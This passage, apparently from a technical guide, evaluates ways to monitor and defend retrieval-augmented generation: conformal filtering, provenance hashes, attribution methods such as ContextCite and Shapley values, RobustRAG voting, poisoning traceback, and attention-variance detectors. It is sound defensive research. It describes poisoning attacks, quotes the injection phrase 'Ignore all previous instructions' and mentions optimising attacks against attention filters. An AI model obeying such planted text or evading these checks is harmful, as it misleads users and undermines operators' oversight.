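A threshold of 0.7 on the top score is arbitrary unless the operator has tested it. Geissler and colleagues set a threshold for individual passages with conformal prediction, a method that uses cases with known answers to control an error rate. They retrieved ten passages per question with BM25 and rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. They marked a passage as correct if it came from the document known to contain the answer. For one dataset with long documents, the passage also had to share enough wording with the reference answer.

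Suppose the calibration questions produce $n$ correct passages and the operator tolerates an error rate of $\alpha$. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th highest score among those passages. With 99 correct passages and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 90th highest. The system then accepts any passage that scores at or above the threshold.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case doesn't depend on their order. A new correct passage is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the 99 old ones, and it passes if it lands in the first 90. If $\tau$ is the threshold and scores don't tie,

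$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{correct}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The paper states this probability in reverse, as the chance that a trusted passage is correct. That doesn't follow from the method, because the threshold is set using only the scores of correct passages. If every wrong passage scored 0.99, all of them would pass and the guarantee would still hold. "Correct" also refers to the source document, not to whether its contents are true. In the shop example, passage C would pass whenever A and B did.

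Exchangeability can fail because the retriever keeps only ten passages. If it ranks a correct passage 30th, that passage is left out of the calibration, so the threshold is based only on correct passages that were easy to find. To check for this, Geissler and colleagues compute the share of questions with at least one passage that passes the threshold, which should be close to 90% when $\alpha = 0.1$. They also compute the average share of the ten passages that pass. On two sets of financial questions, FinQA and TAT-QA, the two shares were nearly equal, so for most questions either all ten passages passed or none did.

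The researchers then removed untrusted passages before Llama-3-8B wrote its answer, and a judge model rated the answers for consistency. These are six of the 13 datasets:

| Dataset | Questions with a trusted passage | Consistent answers, unfiltered | Consistent answers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| MS MARCO | 94.9% | 68.8% | 74.1% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
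| eManual | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| FinQA | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 6%" is on ExpertQA, but the losses on the last three datasets are larger. Filtering hurt where too few questions had a trusted passage, so an operator should check the share of questions that have one before turning on the filter. A high share isn't always good, either. Adding a reranker raised the share above the expected level because correct passages filled the top ten and pushed out wrong ones that the calibration would otherwise have included.

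The paper's second check uses attention weights to predict whether an answer is consistent with the retrieved text. For each passage $c_i$ of the $K$ retrieved, it computes a lookback ratio,

$$LR(c_i) = \frac{K\,A(c_i)}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{output})},$$

where $A$ is the average attention per token that the model gives to a piece of text while writing. A logistic regression takes these ratios from every layer and attention head and estimates whether the answer is consistent. The abstract reports that it detects inconsistent answers "with a chance of up to 77%". The figure is an AUROC of 0.77, not the share of inconsistent answers that the classifier catches. The AUROC also fell by up to 16% when the researchers tested classifiers on other groups of datasets.

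A version that included attention to the question and the system's instructions reached 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still recommend the weaker version, because the stronger one may have learned, for example, that answers to financial questions are often wrong. Neither version addresses the laptop error, since "90 days" is consistent with passage C.

### Where a passage came from

Passage C's retrieval score is 0.86 whether it is an expired offer, a misread digit or a planted post, but the record of its origin would differ:

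| Origin | Source and who can edit it | Date | Content hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired offer | Promotions page, marketing staff | Last edited in November | Same since November |
| Misread digit | Scanned leaflet, records staff | Scanned three years ago | Same since the scan |
| Planted post | Help forum, any customer | Posted two days ago | New |

A content hash is a short string computed from a text, and any edit to the text almost certainly changes the string. Together with a document identifier and a version number, the hash lets an engineer identify exactly which text the system retrieved, even if someone has since changed or deleted the page.

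The shop could base simple rules on this record. It could stop the system from using forum posts to answer policy questions, give every promotion an expiry date, and send any passage that contradicts the official policy page for review. The last rule would flag passage C wherever it came from, as long as passage A comes from the policy page. It would also have flagged the genuine offer in December, but an employee would have had to review that page only once, because the alarm needn't repeat each time the page is retrieved. The number of reviews therefore depends on how often pages change, not on how many customers ask questions.

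A document's date and author should come from the storage system, because an attacker can write anything in the document itself. Kumar and Sahaym describe an attack called AuthChain that adds timestamps and signs of authority to false passages. In their own design, the system assigns a source identifier when it takes in a document, and the filter ignores any claims in the text about the document itself.

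A hash helps detect edits that look plausible. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks retrieved text before generation. It reached 91% accuracy on one test, but edits within an existing document, such as swapped names, remained hard to detect. A hash exposes edits made after retrieval, like Fasolino's, without storing both versions of the passage, because the hash of the text in the prompt no longer matches the one from the index. This works only if the system normally passes the text on unchanged, since a summariser would alter the hash every time, and if the attacker can't replace the stored hash.

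The case for keeping this record rests more on reasoning than on measured detection rates. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) proposes, as future work, ranking documents by source reliability as well as relevance. Kumar and Sahaym added a trust score for each source to their filter, but they don't count it as a detection result because the sources in their test data revealed which documents were poisoned. Operators would have to measure how many bad pages their own rules catch and how many good ones they wrongly flag.

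Source rules also fail when the error is in a trusted source. If an employee typed 90 instead of 30 on the official policy page, the source and editor would look right and the hash would match. After a complaint, an engineer could still use the version history to find the edit that changed the figure and who made it.

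## How much each document contributed to the answer

An engineer who learns that "90 days" was wrong still has to find out which of the five passages led to it. Neither the retrieval scores nor the citation reliably shows this. The engineer can test it more directly by changing the passages, keeping the question the same and measuring how the answer changes.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes documents that corroborate a statement from documents that contribute to it, meaning that they lead the model to write it. This parallels the distinction between correct and faithful citations. For example, a generator might misread a page about repairs within 60 days and tell a customer that she has 60 days to return her laptop. A test of contribution can find the page that caused this answer, even though no page supports it.

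### Leaving out one document at a time

Let $D$ be the set of retrieved passages, and let $v(S)$ measure the output when the prompt contains only the passages in $S$. The measure can be the probability of the original answer, or simply 1 if the generator writes that answer again and 0 if it doesn't. The leave-one-out contribution of passage $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

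Suppose the shop's generator writes "90 days" whenever passage C is in the prompt and never otherwise. With all five passages, $v$ is 1. Without C, the generator writes "30 days" and $v$ falls to 0, so C's contribution is 1. Removing A, B, D or E leaves the answer at "90 days", so each contributes 0.

Comparing answers in this way works with any commercial interface, but the engineer should turn off random sampling or repeat each run, because otherwise a change may be due to chance. Comparing probabilities reveals smaller effects. If removing A raised the probability of "90 days" from 0.96 to 0.98, A's contribution would be −0.02, meaning A had made the wrong answer slightly less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the probability of the original answer under each changed prompt, which requires an interface that can return the probability of a given text. They can also do this for one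 phrase instead of the whole response. For the laptop answer, the engineer should use only the probability of the number, because the probabilities of the other words have little to do with the return period.

Removing a passage from the prompt does not have the same effect as deleting its page. If the shop deletes the page behind passage C, the retriever returns a sixth passage in its place, and that passage might repeat the holiday offer. The engineer should therefore rerun the question, including the search, before closing the case.

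Leave-one-out fails when two documents can produce the same error. Suppose the shop published its offer on two pages, and the retriever returns both passage C and an identical copy. Removing either one leaves the other, so the answer stays at "90 days" and every passage gets a contribution of 0, including both copies. The engineer would see the same zeros if the generator had answered from its training. She can tell these cases apart by running the generator once more without any documents. If it still writes "90 days", it didn't need the documents; otherwise, the error came from the documents, but no single one was necessary for it.

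### Dividing the effect among documents

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, handles copies better. It averages a passage's effect over every combination of the other passages:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages. The result is the average change that passage $i$ makes when the passages are added to an empty prompt one by one, taken over every possible order. With two copies of C, the copy added first changes the answer to "90 days", and the other changes nothing. Each copy is added before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

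According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four standard axioms. Three of them are enough to determine the values in the laptop example. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the documents' total effect, symmetry gives equal values to documents that always contribute equally, and the null-document axiom gives 0 to a document that never changes the result. Calculating the values exactly requires a run for every subset of passages, so in practice researchers approximate them.

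If an attacker plants five pages with the same false figure, the effect is split among them and each has a Shapley value of 0.2. An alarm that flags any document responsible for more than half of an answer would miss all five. The engineer should therefore add up the values of passages that give the same answer and compare the total with the threshold.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the cost by replacing the generator's behaviour with a simpler formula. A language model breaks the answer into key points and gives each source $i$ a score $s_{i,j}$ for how well it supports point $j$. The value of a set of sources is then

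$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{i,j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of the point. Only the best-supporting source counts for each point, and a program can compute exact Shapley values from the scores without running the generator again. If two pages support a single point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the stronger page gets 0.6 and the weaker 0.3. These numbers measure corroboration, however. If the generator had answered from its training, a page that happened to agree would still receive the credit. MaxShapley's purpose is to share credit fairly among sources, and for that purpose this may be acceptable. An engineer looking for the cause of an error needs a method that reruns the generator.

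### Estimating contributions from random removals

ContextCite estimates contributions from a modest number of random removals. It divides the retrieved text into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a random vector $z$ of zeros and ones that determines which sources to keep, with each source equally likely to stay or go.
2. It computes the probability $p(z)$ of the original answer given the sources that remain.
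3. It converts the probability to a logit, $g(z) = \ln\frac{p(z)}{1-p(z)}$, because a linear formula can produce values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible for a probability.
4. After $n$ such runs, it fits a linear model, called a surrogate, that predicts the logit from the sources in the prompt.

The surrogate and the quantity that the fit minimises are

$$\hat g(z) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(z_j) - \hat g(z_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

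The weight $w_i$ is the contribution of source $i$. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which tries to estimate contributions from attention weights with less computation, explains that a model often relies on only a few sources, so the penalty can let the fit work with fewer runs than there are sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences.

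Suppose each passage in the laptop request counts as one source, and the probability of "90 days" is 0.98 with passage C and 0.02 without it. The logits are 3.89 and −3.89, so C's weight is about 7.78 and the other passages' weights are about 0. If the prompt contains two copies of C, removing one has an effect only in the half of the runs where the other is also absent, so each copy's weight falls to about 3.89.

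With more copies, the surrogate's weights shrink faster than the Shapley values. The table shows each page's share of the total effect under each method, assuming any one page is enough to produce the error. The surrogate's shares are for a fit with many runs and no penalty.

| Pages that give 90 days | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
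| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With five copies, a page affects the answer only if the random draw has removed the other four, which happens in one run out of 16. The surrogate's weights for the pages then add up to only 0.31, which is less than the full effect. Simultaneously removing all the passages that give 90 days would recover the full effect.

Researchers can test a method of this kind by removing the sources it ranks highest and measuring how far the probability of the answer drops. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on question answering and news summaries. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat all the methods they compared it with, including rankings by embedding similarity. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, for example by using a smaller model in place of the generator, though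 smaller models reproduce the generator's dependence on its sources less accurately.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether ContextCite can locate an attack. They inserted instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions" into the context, along with attack text written by an optimisation program. ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases. This is strong evidence that it can find a single dominant source, but these attacks visibly take over the response. Planted pages that all repeat the same plausible false figure would be harder to find, for the reason the table shows.

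The 95% figure is also not a detection rate, because every answer that depends on documents has a most influential source. Passage C contributed as much in December, when the 90-day offer was real, as it did in February. A high contribution is suspicious only when combined with other information, such as the record of where the passage came from. For instance, the shop could send an answer for review if it depends mainly on a forum post.

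Another of the paper's applications gives a model its own answer and only the most influential sources, then asks whether the answer is correct. Llama-3-8B was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones this way than with the whole context. For the laptop answer, though, the method would keep only passage C, so "90 days" would pass the check. The full context would also have included the two passages that give 30 days.

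### What happened when researchers changed one passage

In CUE-R, Jain and Vedam measured how much an answer depends on a single passage by removing, replacing or duplicating that passage. The replacement was a passage on a related topic that didn't support the answer. They gave Qwen-3 8B five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions and had it return an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a list of the passages it had used. They preferred to alter a passage that the model listed and the dataset marked as supporting evidence.

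Confidence error is $|c - y|$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Change to the chosen passage | Correct answers | Average confidence error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.422 |
| Removed | 0.285 | 0.639 |
| Replaced | 0.270 | 0.667 |
| Duplicated | 0.585 | 0.424 |

In a separate run without any passages, the model answered 22.0% of the questions correctly. Removing one well-chosen passage therefore eliminated about four fifths of the benefit of retrieval. The removed passage was correct, so this test simulates a missing document, not a false one.

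The model was still too confident after the removal. It answered 71.5% of the questions wrongly, and its average confidence error was 0.639. That means its average confidence in the wrong answers was at least about 0.5, and about 0.89 if it was fully confident in its right answers. In one case, after the researchers replaced a passage about a manga illustrator, the model switched from one wrong birth year to another, and its confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

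Adding a copy didn't change the share of correct answers, but it did shift which passages the model listed as evidence. To quantify such shifts, Jain and Vedam combine the change in the list, the answer and the confidence:

$$0.5\,\Big(1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}\Big) + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer changed}] + 0.2\,|c - c'|$$

$E$ and $E'$ are the passages that the model lists before and after the change. The average was 0.074 after duplication and 0.632 after removal. The model reports this list itself, so the list has the same weakness as citations. The unchanged average can also hide changes to individual answers. In a check on 60 questions, adding a copy right after the original changed whether the answer was correct in up to 6.7% of cases.

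The results were similar on GPT-5.2, a newer model. On 100 questions of the same kind, removal reduced the proportion of correct answers from 0.690 to 0.480 and raised the confidence error from 0.309 to 0.408. Duplication reduced the proportion correct to 0.670, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jain and Vedam also looked for cases that single removals miss. They found 51 questions for which the retriever had returned at least two supporting passages, then removed each passage separately and both together. For seven of these questions (13.7%), only the joint removal did harm. In one, the model had to identify a book series from articles about *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. It named the right series with either article, but a different one with neither. This pattern suggests that the passages were substitutes, because either was enough, although the paper calls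 them complementary. Leave-one-out would have given each passage a contribution of 0.

Removing one passage at a time was informative for most of the 51 questions. On average, removing both passages lowered the answer's word overlap with the reference by only 0.046 more than removing whichever single passage lowered it most. Trying single removals first, and testing pairs only when no single removal changes the answer, could therefore take less computation.

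Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining passages, which can affect the answer. Jain and Vedam therefore describe their results as sensitivity to a change in the prompt and avoid stronger claims about causes. An operator could estimate this side effect by removing off-topic passages as a control.

### Retrieval rank and actual use

A monitor could compare the documents the generator used with the retriever's ranking. Randl and colleagues built the RAG-E framework to do this. It generates an answer from all the documents, then keeps that answer fixed while changing the set of documents in the prompt. It records how the probability of each token in the answer changes and uses these changes to estimate each document's Shapley value for each token.

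For larger sets of documents, RAG-E runs the generator on a sample of subsets instead of every subset. It draws the subsets in pairs, so that each document is in exactly one of the two. It then takes many smaller samples from the completed runs, estimates the Shapley values from each sample and averages the estimates, without running the generator again. In tests with five documents, where the exact values were available, the averages were closer to the exact values than estimates from KernelSHAP, a standard method.

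Randl and colleagues report that their estimates identify influential documents much better than ContextCite does, and they attribute this to scoring each output token separately. They compared the methods on whole responses. ContextCite can also score a chosen phrase, so the difference may be smaller for an engineer who only wants to know where "90" came from.

The framework then computes an alignment score, the Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator (WARG). It adds up each document's values over the answer's tokens and divides the positive totals by their sum. A document counts as used if its share is more than $1.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of documents. If $h$ documents count as used,

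$$\text{WARG} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{used}} - \bar r_{\text{unused}}}{\bar r_{\text{top } h} - \bar r_{\text{rest}}},$$

where each $\bar r$ is an average retrieval score. The result is 1 if the generator used exactly the documents that the retriever ranked highest, and it falls below 0 if the used documents had lower scores on average than the others.

A high WARG score is not evidence that an answer is true, as the laptop request shows. The generator used only passage C, which scored 0.86, while the other four passages averaged 0.7125. Since C was also the top passage, the numerator and denominator are equal and WARG is 1. If the generator had instead used only passage A and correctly written "30 days", WARG would have been 0.83. The wrong answer is better aligned than the right one because the retriever ranked the false passage first. Randl and colleagues warn that users may mistake a high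 score for evidence that an answer is true.

The experiments covered two retrievers, three generators and three sets of questions, with ten retrieved documents per question. The retriever's top document fell outside the generator's three most used documents in 16.0% to 77.5% of queries, depending on the combination. Both extremes came from the DRAGON retriever, the lowest with Qwen 2.5 7B on QAMPARI, a set of questions with several answers each, and the highest with Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA.

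If the generator's use of documents were unrelated to their rank, the top-ranked document would fall outside the three it used most in 70% of queries. Llama's result on PopQA was close to this, so the retriever's ranking there was almost no guide to which documents Llama used. The paper calls such cases "wasted retrieval", but ignoring the top document can be the right choice if that document is irrelevant or false. The figures are also somewhat noisy, because the generators mostly relied heavily on a few documents and hardly at all on the rest, so the order among the rest means little.

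Alignment did have some connection with correct answers. Among answers that contained a correct label, high alignment was more than twice as common as low alignment on PopQA, and more than four times as common on QAMPARI. But these tests used uncorrupted documents. When the top-ranked document is usually good, a generator that uses it will usually do well. If an attacker gets a false page to the top of the ranking, high alignment no longer indicates a correct answer.

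### Answering from each passage separately

The methods so far measure how much each passage contributed to an answer that the generator wrote from all the passages together. An operator can instead limit what any one passage can contribute. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an isolate-then-aggregate system called RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage, or each small group of passages, without seeing the others, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

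In the laptop request, passages A and B would each produce "30 days", C would produce "90 days", and D and E would produce "I don't know". By majority vote, the answer is "30 days".

A vote can also guarantee that an attacker won't change the answer. Suppose the system retrieves $k$ passages and an attacker controls at most $k'$ of them. If one answer leads by more than $k'$ votes among the $k - k'$ clean passages that the attacker can't push out of the results, no text in the attacker's passages can change the outcome, because they can add at most $k'$ votes to another answer. In the shop's case, "30 days" leads by two votes to none among the clean passages, so one false passage can't overturn the lead, but two can force a tie.

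Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "30 days" and "You have a month". RobustRAG offers two other ways to combine them. One extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count. The other needs access to token probabilities. At each step of writing the answer, it adds up the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each passage separately, so no passage can change any token's total by more than 1.

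The keyword threshold needs care when there are few passages. A keyword stays if its count is at least $\min(\alpha m, \beta)$, where $m$ is the number of passages that gave an answer. The paper uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$ for short answers. In the laptop request, $m$ is 3, so the threshold is 0.6 and "90" stays in the list with "30", even though it appears only once. The final prompt doesn't include the counts, so the model could still pick the wrong number. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold would be 1.5 and only "30" would remain.

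Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google searches and one malicious passage. On 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, RobustRAG using Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary RAG system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that no single malicious passage would make the answer wrong. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, RobustRAG answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%, compared with 16% and 80% for the ordinary system. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the task and settings.

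The guarantee depends on how many passages are corrupt. When five of the ten were corrupt, the share of questions with a guarantee fell to zero. A majority vote can also reject the right answer without an attacker. In December, one page correctly announced the 90-day offer while two pages still gave the normal 30 days, so the vote would have chosen 30 days.

Isolation is least suitable for questions that need facts from several documents. Suppose a customer asks which of two laptops has the longer return period, and each laptop has its own page. A model that sees only one page can't answer, so every separate run may end in "I don't know". Larger groups make it more likely that both pages are in the same group, but they reduce the number of votes, and one false page can corrupt its whole group's answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages. They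 suggest splitting questions that do into simpler ones and applying the method to each, but leave this for future work.

The separate answers are useful for monitoring even if the shop doesn't use the vote. An engineer who finds "30, 30, 90, don't know, don't know" in the log can see both figures and which passages they came from.

### From a reported error to the document behind it

Several recent systems start from a bad answer and search for the text responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one such system, RAGForensics. A user who notices a wrong answer presses a feedback button, which sends the question and answer to the operator. RAGForensics then uses a language model to look for planted texts in the collection.

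A complaint doesn't prove that a document was at fault. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), which introduces a tracing method called RAGOrigin, suggests putting the question to the model without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the paper attributes the error to the model. That conclusion can be premature, because a retrieved page may contain the same mistake and would still cause errors after the shop replaces the model. The engineer should check the passages whether or not the model repeats the error.

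RAGOrigin reports that its method remained effective both when the user did not report the exact words of the answer and when the collection had changed before the investigation started, as can happen with real complaints. An operator who stores the retrieved text with each request avoids much of the problem of a changed collection.

*Who Taught the Lie?* acknowledges that an attacker can also abuse tracing by filing false complaints to get good documents removed. At the shop, a fraudster could report a correct "30 days" as an error. An accurate tracing method would then identify passages A and B, because they produced that answer, and deleting them automatically would leave only passage C. A person who knows the policy should therefore confirm that the answer was wrong before anyone removes a page.

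*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search from documents to spans of characters. Its system, RAGCharacter, works from the logged record of the request and can handle models behind commercial interfaces. It distinguishes the passages the retriever returned from the smaller set that reached the generator, so the log has to contain both. Finding the exact span is useful when most of a page is correct, because the shop could fix the "90" on a long returns page without deleting the rest.

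All these systems wait for someone to notice the error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for planted answers before the generator responds. Their method, TRACE, uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to an input would affect the model's output. For each token vector $x_i$ in a retrieved document, it computes

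$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \big\|\nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x)\big\|_2,$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". It collects the most influential words and phrases from each document and keeps those that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these phrases in place of $y$, and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur across documents. Computing gradients requires running the model on one's own machines.

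The researchers tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG attacks with five planted documents per question and five retrieved. At a balanced setting, it detected 88.13% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 13.16% of clean retrievals, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. At these rates, if 100 of the shop's 100,000 requests were poisoned, fewer than 1% of TRACE's alarms would be correct.

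At a more sensitive setting, TRACE also identified at least part of the attacker's intended answer in about 90% of attacks on two of the question sets and in over 70% on HotpotQA. At that setting, it detected 98.97% of attacks on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B and took 1.21 seconds per question, while RAGForensics detected 95.88% and took 9.03 seconds. The comparison doesn't include false alarm rates, so it isn't enough to judge which system is more useful on ordinary traffic.

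Many false alarms came from clean documents that agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and the false alarm rate on these rose to 39.22%. A shop that repeats its 30-day policy on every product page could therefore trigger a false alarm. TRACE would also miss the original laptop error, because at the balanced setting a phrase must recur in at least four documents, and only passage C contains the 90-day figure.

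## Attention to the retrieved documents

Measuring a passage's contribution by removing it takes at least one extra run of the generator, but attention weights need no extra run because the generator computes them as it writes. If they showed that the "90" in the laptop answer came mostly from passage C, a monitor could immediately flag the answer and name the passage. Researchers have built poisoning detectors on this idea, assuming that a planted passage receives an unusually large share of the attention while clean passages divide it more evenly.

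### From attention weights to one number per document

Each attention weight belongs to one head in one layer and links one output token to one input token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so when it writes the "90" in the answer, it computes 1,024 separate weights for the "90" in passage C. Choudhary and colleagues average these over all heads and layers. Call the result $A_{ij}$, the mean attention from output token $i$ to input token $j$. For each passage $z_t$, they then add up the attention from all $l$ tokens of the answer to the $\alpha$ tokens in the passage that receive the most:

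$$\text{Score}_\alpha(z_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{l}\;\sum_{j \in \text{Top}_\alpha(z_t)} A_{ij}$$

Dividing by the total for all $k$ retrieved passages gives the normalised passage attention score (NPAS), which is the passage's share of the attention:

$$\text{NPAS}(z_t) = \frac{\text{Score}_\alpha(z_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{Score}_\alpha(z_i)}$$

The shares always add up to 1, even if the generator gave little attention to any passage and answered from its training. A large share therefore means only that a passage received more attention than the others.

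The limit of $\alpha$ tokens corrects for length, because a long passage could otherwise collect a high score simply by having more tokens. Choudhary and colleagues tried limits of 5 and 10 tokens and no limit at all. Ren and colleagues instead count every token in the passage and divide the total by the passage's length in tokens, $L_t$. They call the result document attention density:

$$\text{Density}(z_t) = \frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{j \in z_t}\;\sum_{i=1}^{l} A_{ij}$$

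Density has its own bias, against long passages in which a few tokens receive most of the attention. Suppose two passages each receive a total attention of 0.10, nearly all of it on the number of days. If one has 40 tokens and the other 200, their densities are 0.0025 and 0.0005, so the longer passage appears to matter one-fifth as much.

To summarise how concentrated the attention is, Ren and colleagues turn the densities into shares $\hat w_k$ that add up to 1 and compute their entropy:

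$$H_{\text{doc}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat w_k \ln \hat w_k$$

This is the entropy used for token probabilities, applied to documents. If passages A to E in the laptop request have attention shares of 0.12, 0.08, 0.70, 0.06 and 0.04, the entropy is 1.00. Five equal shares would give 1.61, the highest possible value for five passages, and a single passage with all the attention would give 0. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of passages, so it rises to 2.30 for ten. An operator who changes how many passages the system retrieves therefore has to set a new threshold.

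### Removing the passage with the most attention

Choudhary and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention reveals that one of ten retrieved passages was planted. In one of their examples, the question is how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer is 5, but the planted passage gives 3. When Llama 2 generated "3", the tokens "3", "of" and "6" in the planted passage each received more attention than many entire clean passages.

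The researchers measured this concentration as the variance of the shares, expressed as percentages. For each question, they compared a clean and a corrupted retrieved set and guessed that the one with the higher variance was corrupted. This was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The results ranged from 41% to 99%, depending on the model, the questions, the attack and the token limit. They cover only attacks that had changed the answer of an unprotected system. A monitor on live traffic has a harder task because it has no clean version of the same request to compare.

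The length of the planted passages may have helped in some of these tests. The researchers included the text of each PoisonedRAG attack twice in its passage, making the planted passages about twice as long as the clean ones. Against this attack, the score with no token limit gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set. Against an injected instruction about as long as a clean passage, a limit of 5 or 10 tokens usually did best.

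The comparison of pairs leads to a filter that works on a single request, the Attention-Variance Filter:

1. It sorts the passages by their attention scores, because models give slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt.
2. It computes each passage's share of the attention and the variance of the shares.
3. If the variance is above a threshold, it removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation.
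4. It stops when the variance falls to the threshold or it has removed as many passages as the operator expects an attacker to control.

With ten passages and an expected corruption rate of one in ten, the filter removes at most one passage. The researchers set the variance threshold at 26.2, the average for clean requests to Llama 2 plus one standard deviation. If nine passages received equal attention, the variance would reach the threshold when the tenth received about 25% of the total, two and a half times an even share.

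Without the filter, an injected instruction made Llama 2 give the attacker's answer to 88.2% of questions from RealtimeQA, the set about recent news. The filter reduced this to between 1.6% and 5.0%, depending on the token limit. It was less effective with a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On Natural Questions, the same attack succeeded 19.3% to 29.3% of the time with the filter and 33.0% without it. This may be because a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought and directs much of its attention to that text instead of the passages.

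On clean retrieval, accuracy fell by an average of 4% to 6%, but some losses were larger. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on RealtimeQA dropped from 69.8% to between 61.6% and 63.0%.

The filter also often removed a passage when nothing was wrong. The table gives the share of clean requests that lost a passage when the score had no token limit.

| Question set | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
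| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 11% | 9% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 26% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 36% | 36% |

The average false positive rate is 24%. Raising the threshold from 26.2 to 40 reduces it to 17%. Choudhary and colleagues accept this rate because losing one of ten mostly clean passages rarely changes the answer. That is a fair defence of a filter, but it doesn't make the same threshold suitable for an alarm. If 100 of the shop's 100,000 requests were poisoned and the alarm caught every one, it would also go off on about 24,000 clean requests, and only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

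Users can't access GPT-4o's attention weights, so the researchers computed the scores with Mistral-7B. With the filter, PoisonedRAG's success against GPT-4o on RealtimeQA fell from 26.6% to between 9.2% and 11.0%. A smaller open model can help protect a commercial one, but Mistral-7B's weights are evidence of how that model processes the passages, and GPT-4o may have relied on different ones. An engineer who uses a stand-in model should treat its highest-ranked passage as only a possible cause of the answer until a test on the actual generator confirms it.

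The paper states four assumptions:

- The attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages.
- The clean passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The defender can read attention weights, either the generator's own or those of a stand-in.
- The attacker wants a particular answer and plants text that states or strongly implies it.

The laptop request in February meets the first two assumptions, since passages A and B give 30 days and only C gives 90. The filter would remove passage C, and the generator could then answer "30 days". In December, the filter would also have removed the genuine offer. Many of the shop's other questions break the second assumption, because only one page contains the answer. Attackers can also partly defeat the filter by optimising their text against the attention signal.

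### A classifier trained on attention

Ren and colleagues' detector, D-SCAN, classifies a whole request as clean or poisoned rather than removing passages. It is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples, and its inputs are the density, variance and entropy of the attention, computed both for tokens and for documents.

Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five retrieved documents per question. In half of the cases, PoisonedRAG documents replaced two of the five. D-SCAN can use the attention from a single answer or combine it over ten answers to the same prompt. They also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, to spot the poisoning without any training for the task. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

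| Question set | D-SCAN, one answer | D-SCAN, ten answers | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| MuSiQue | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

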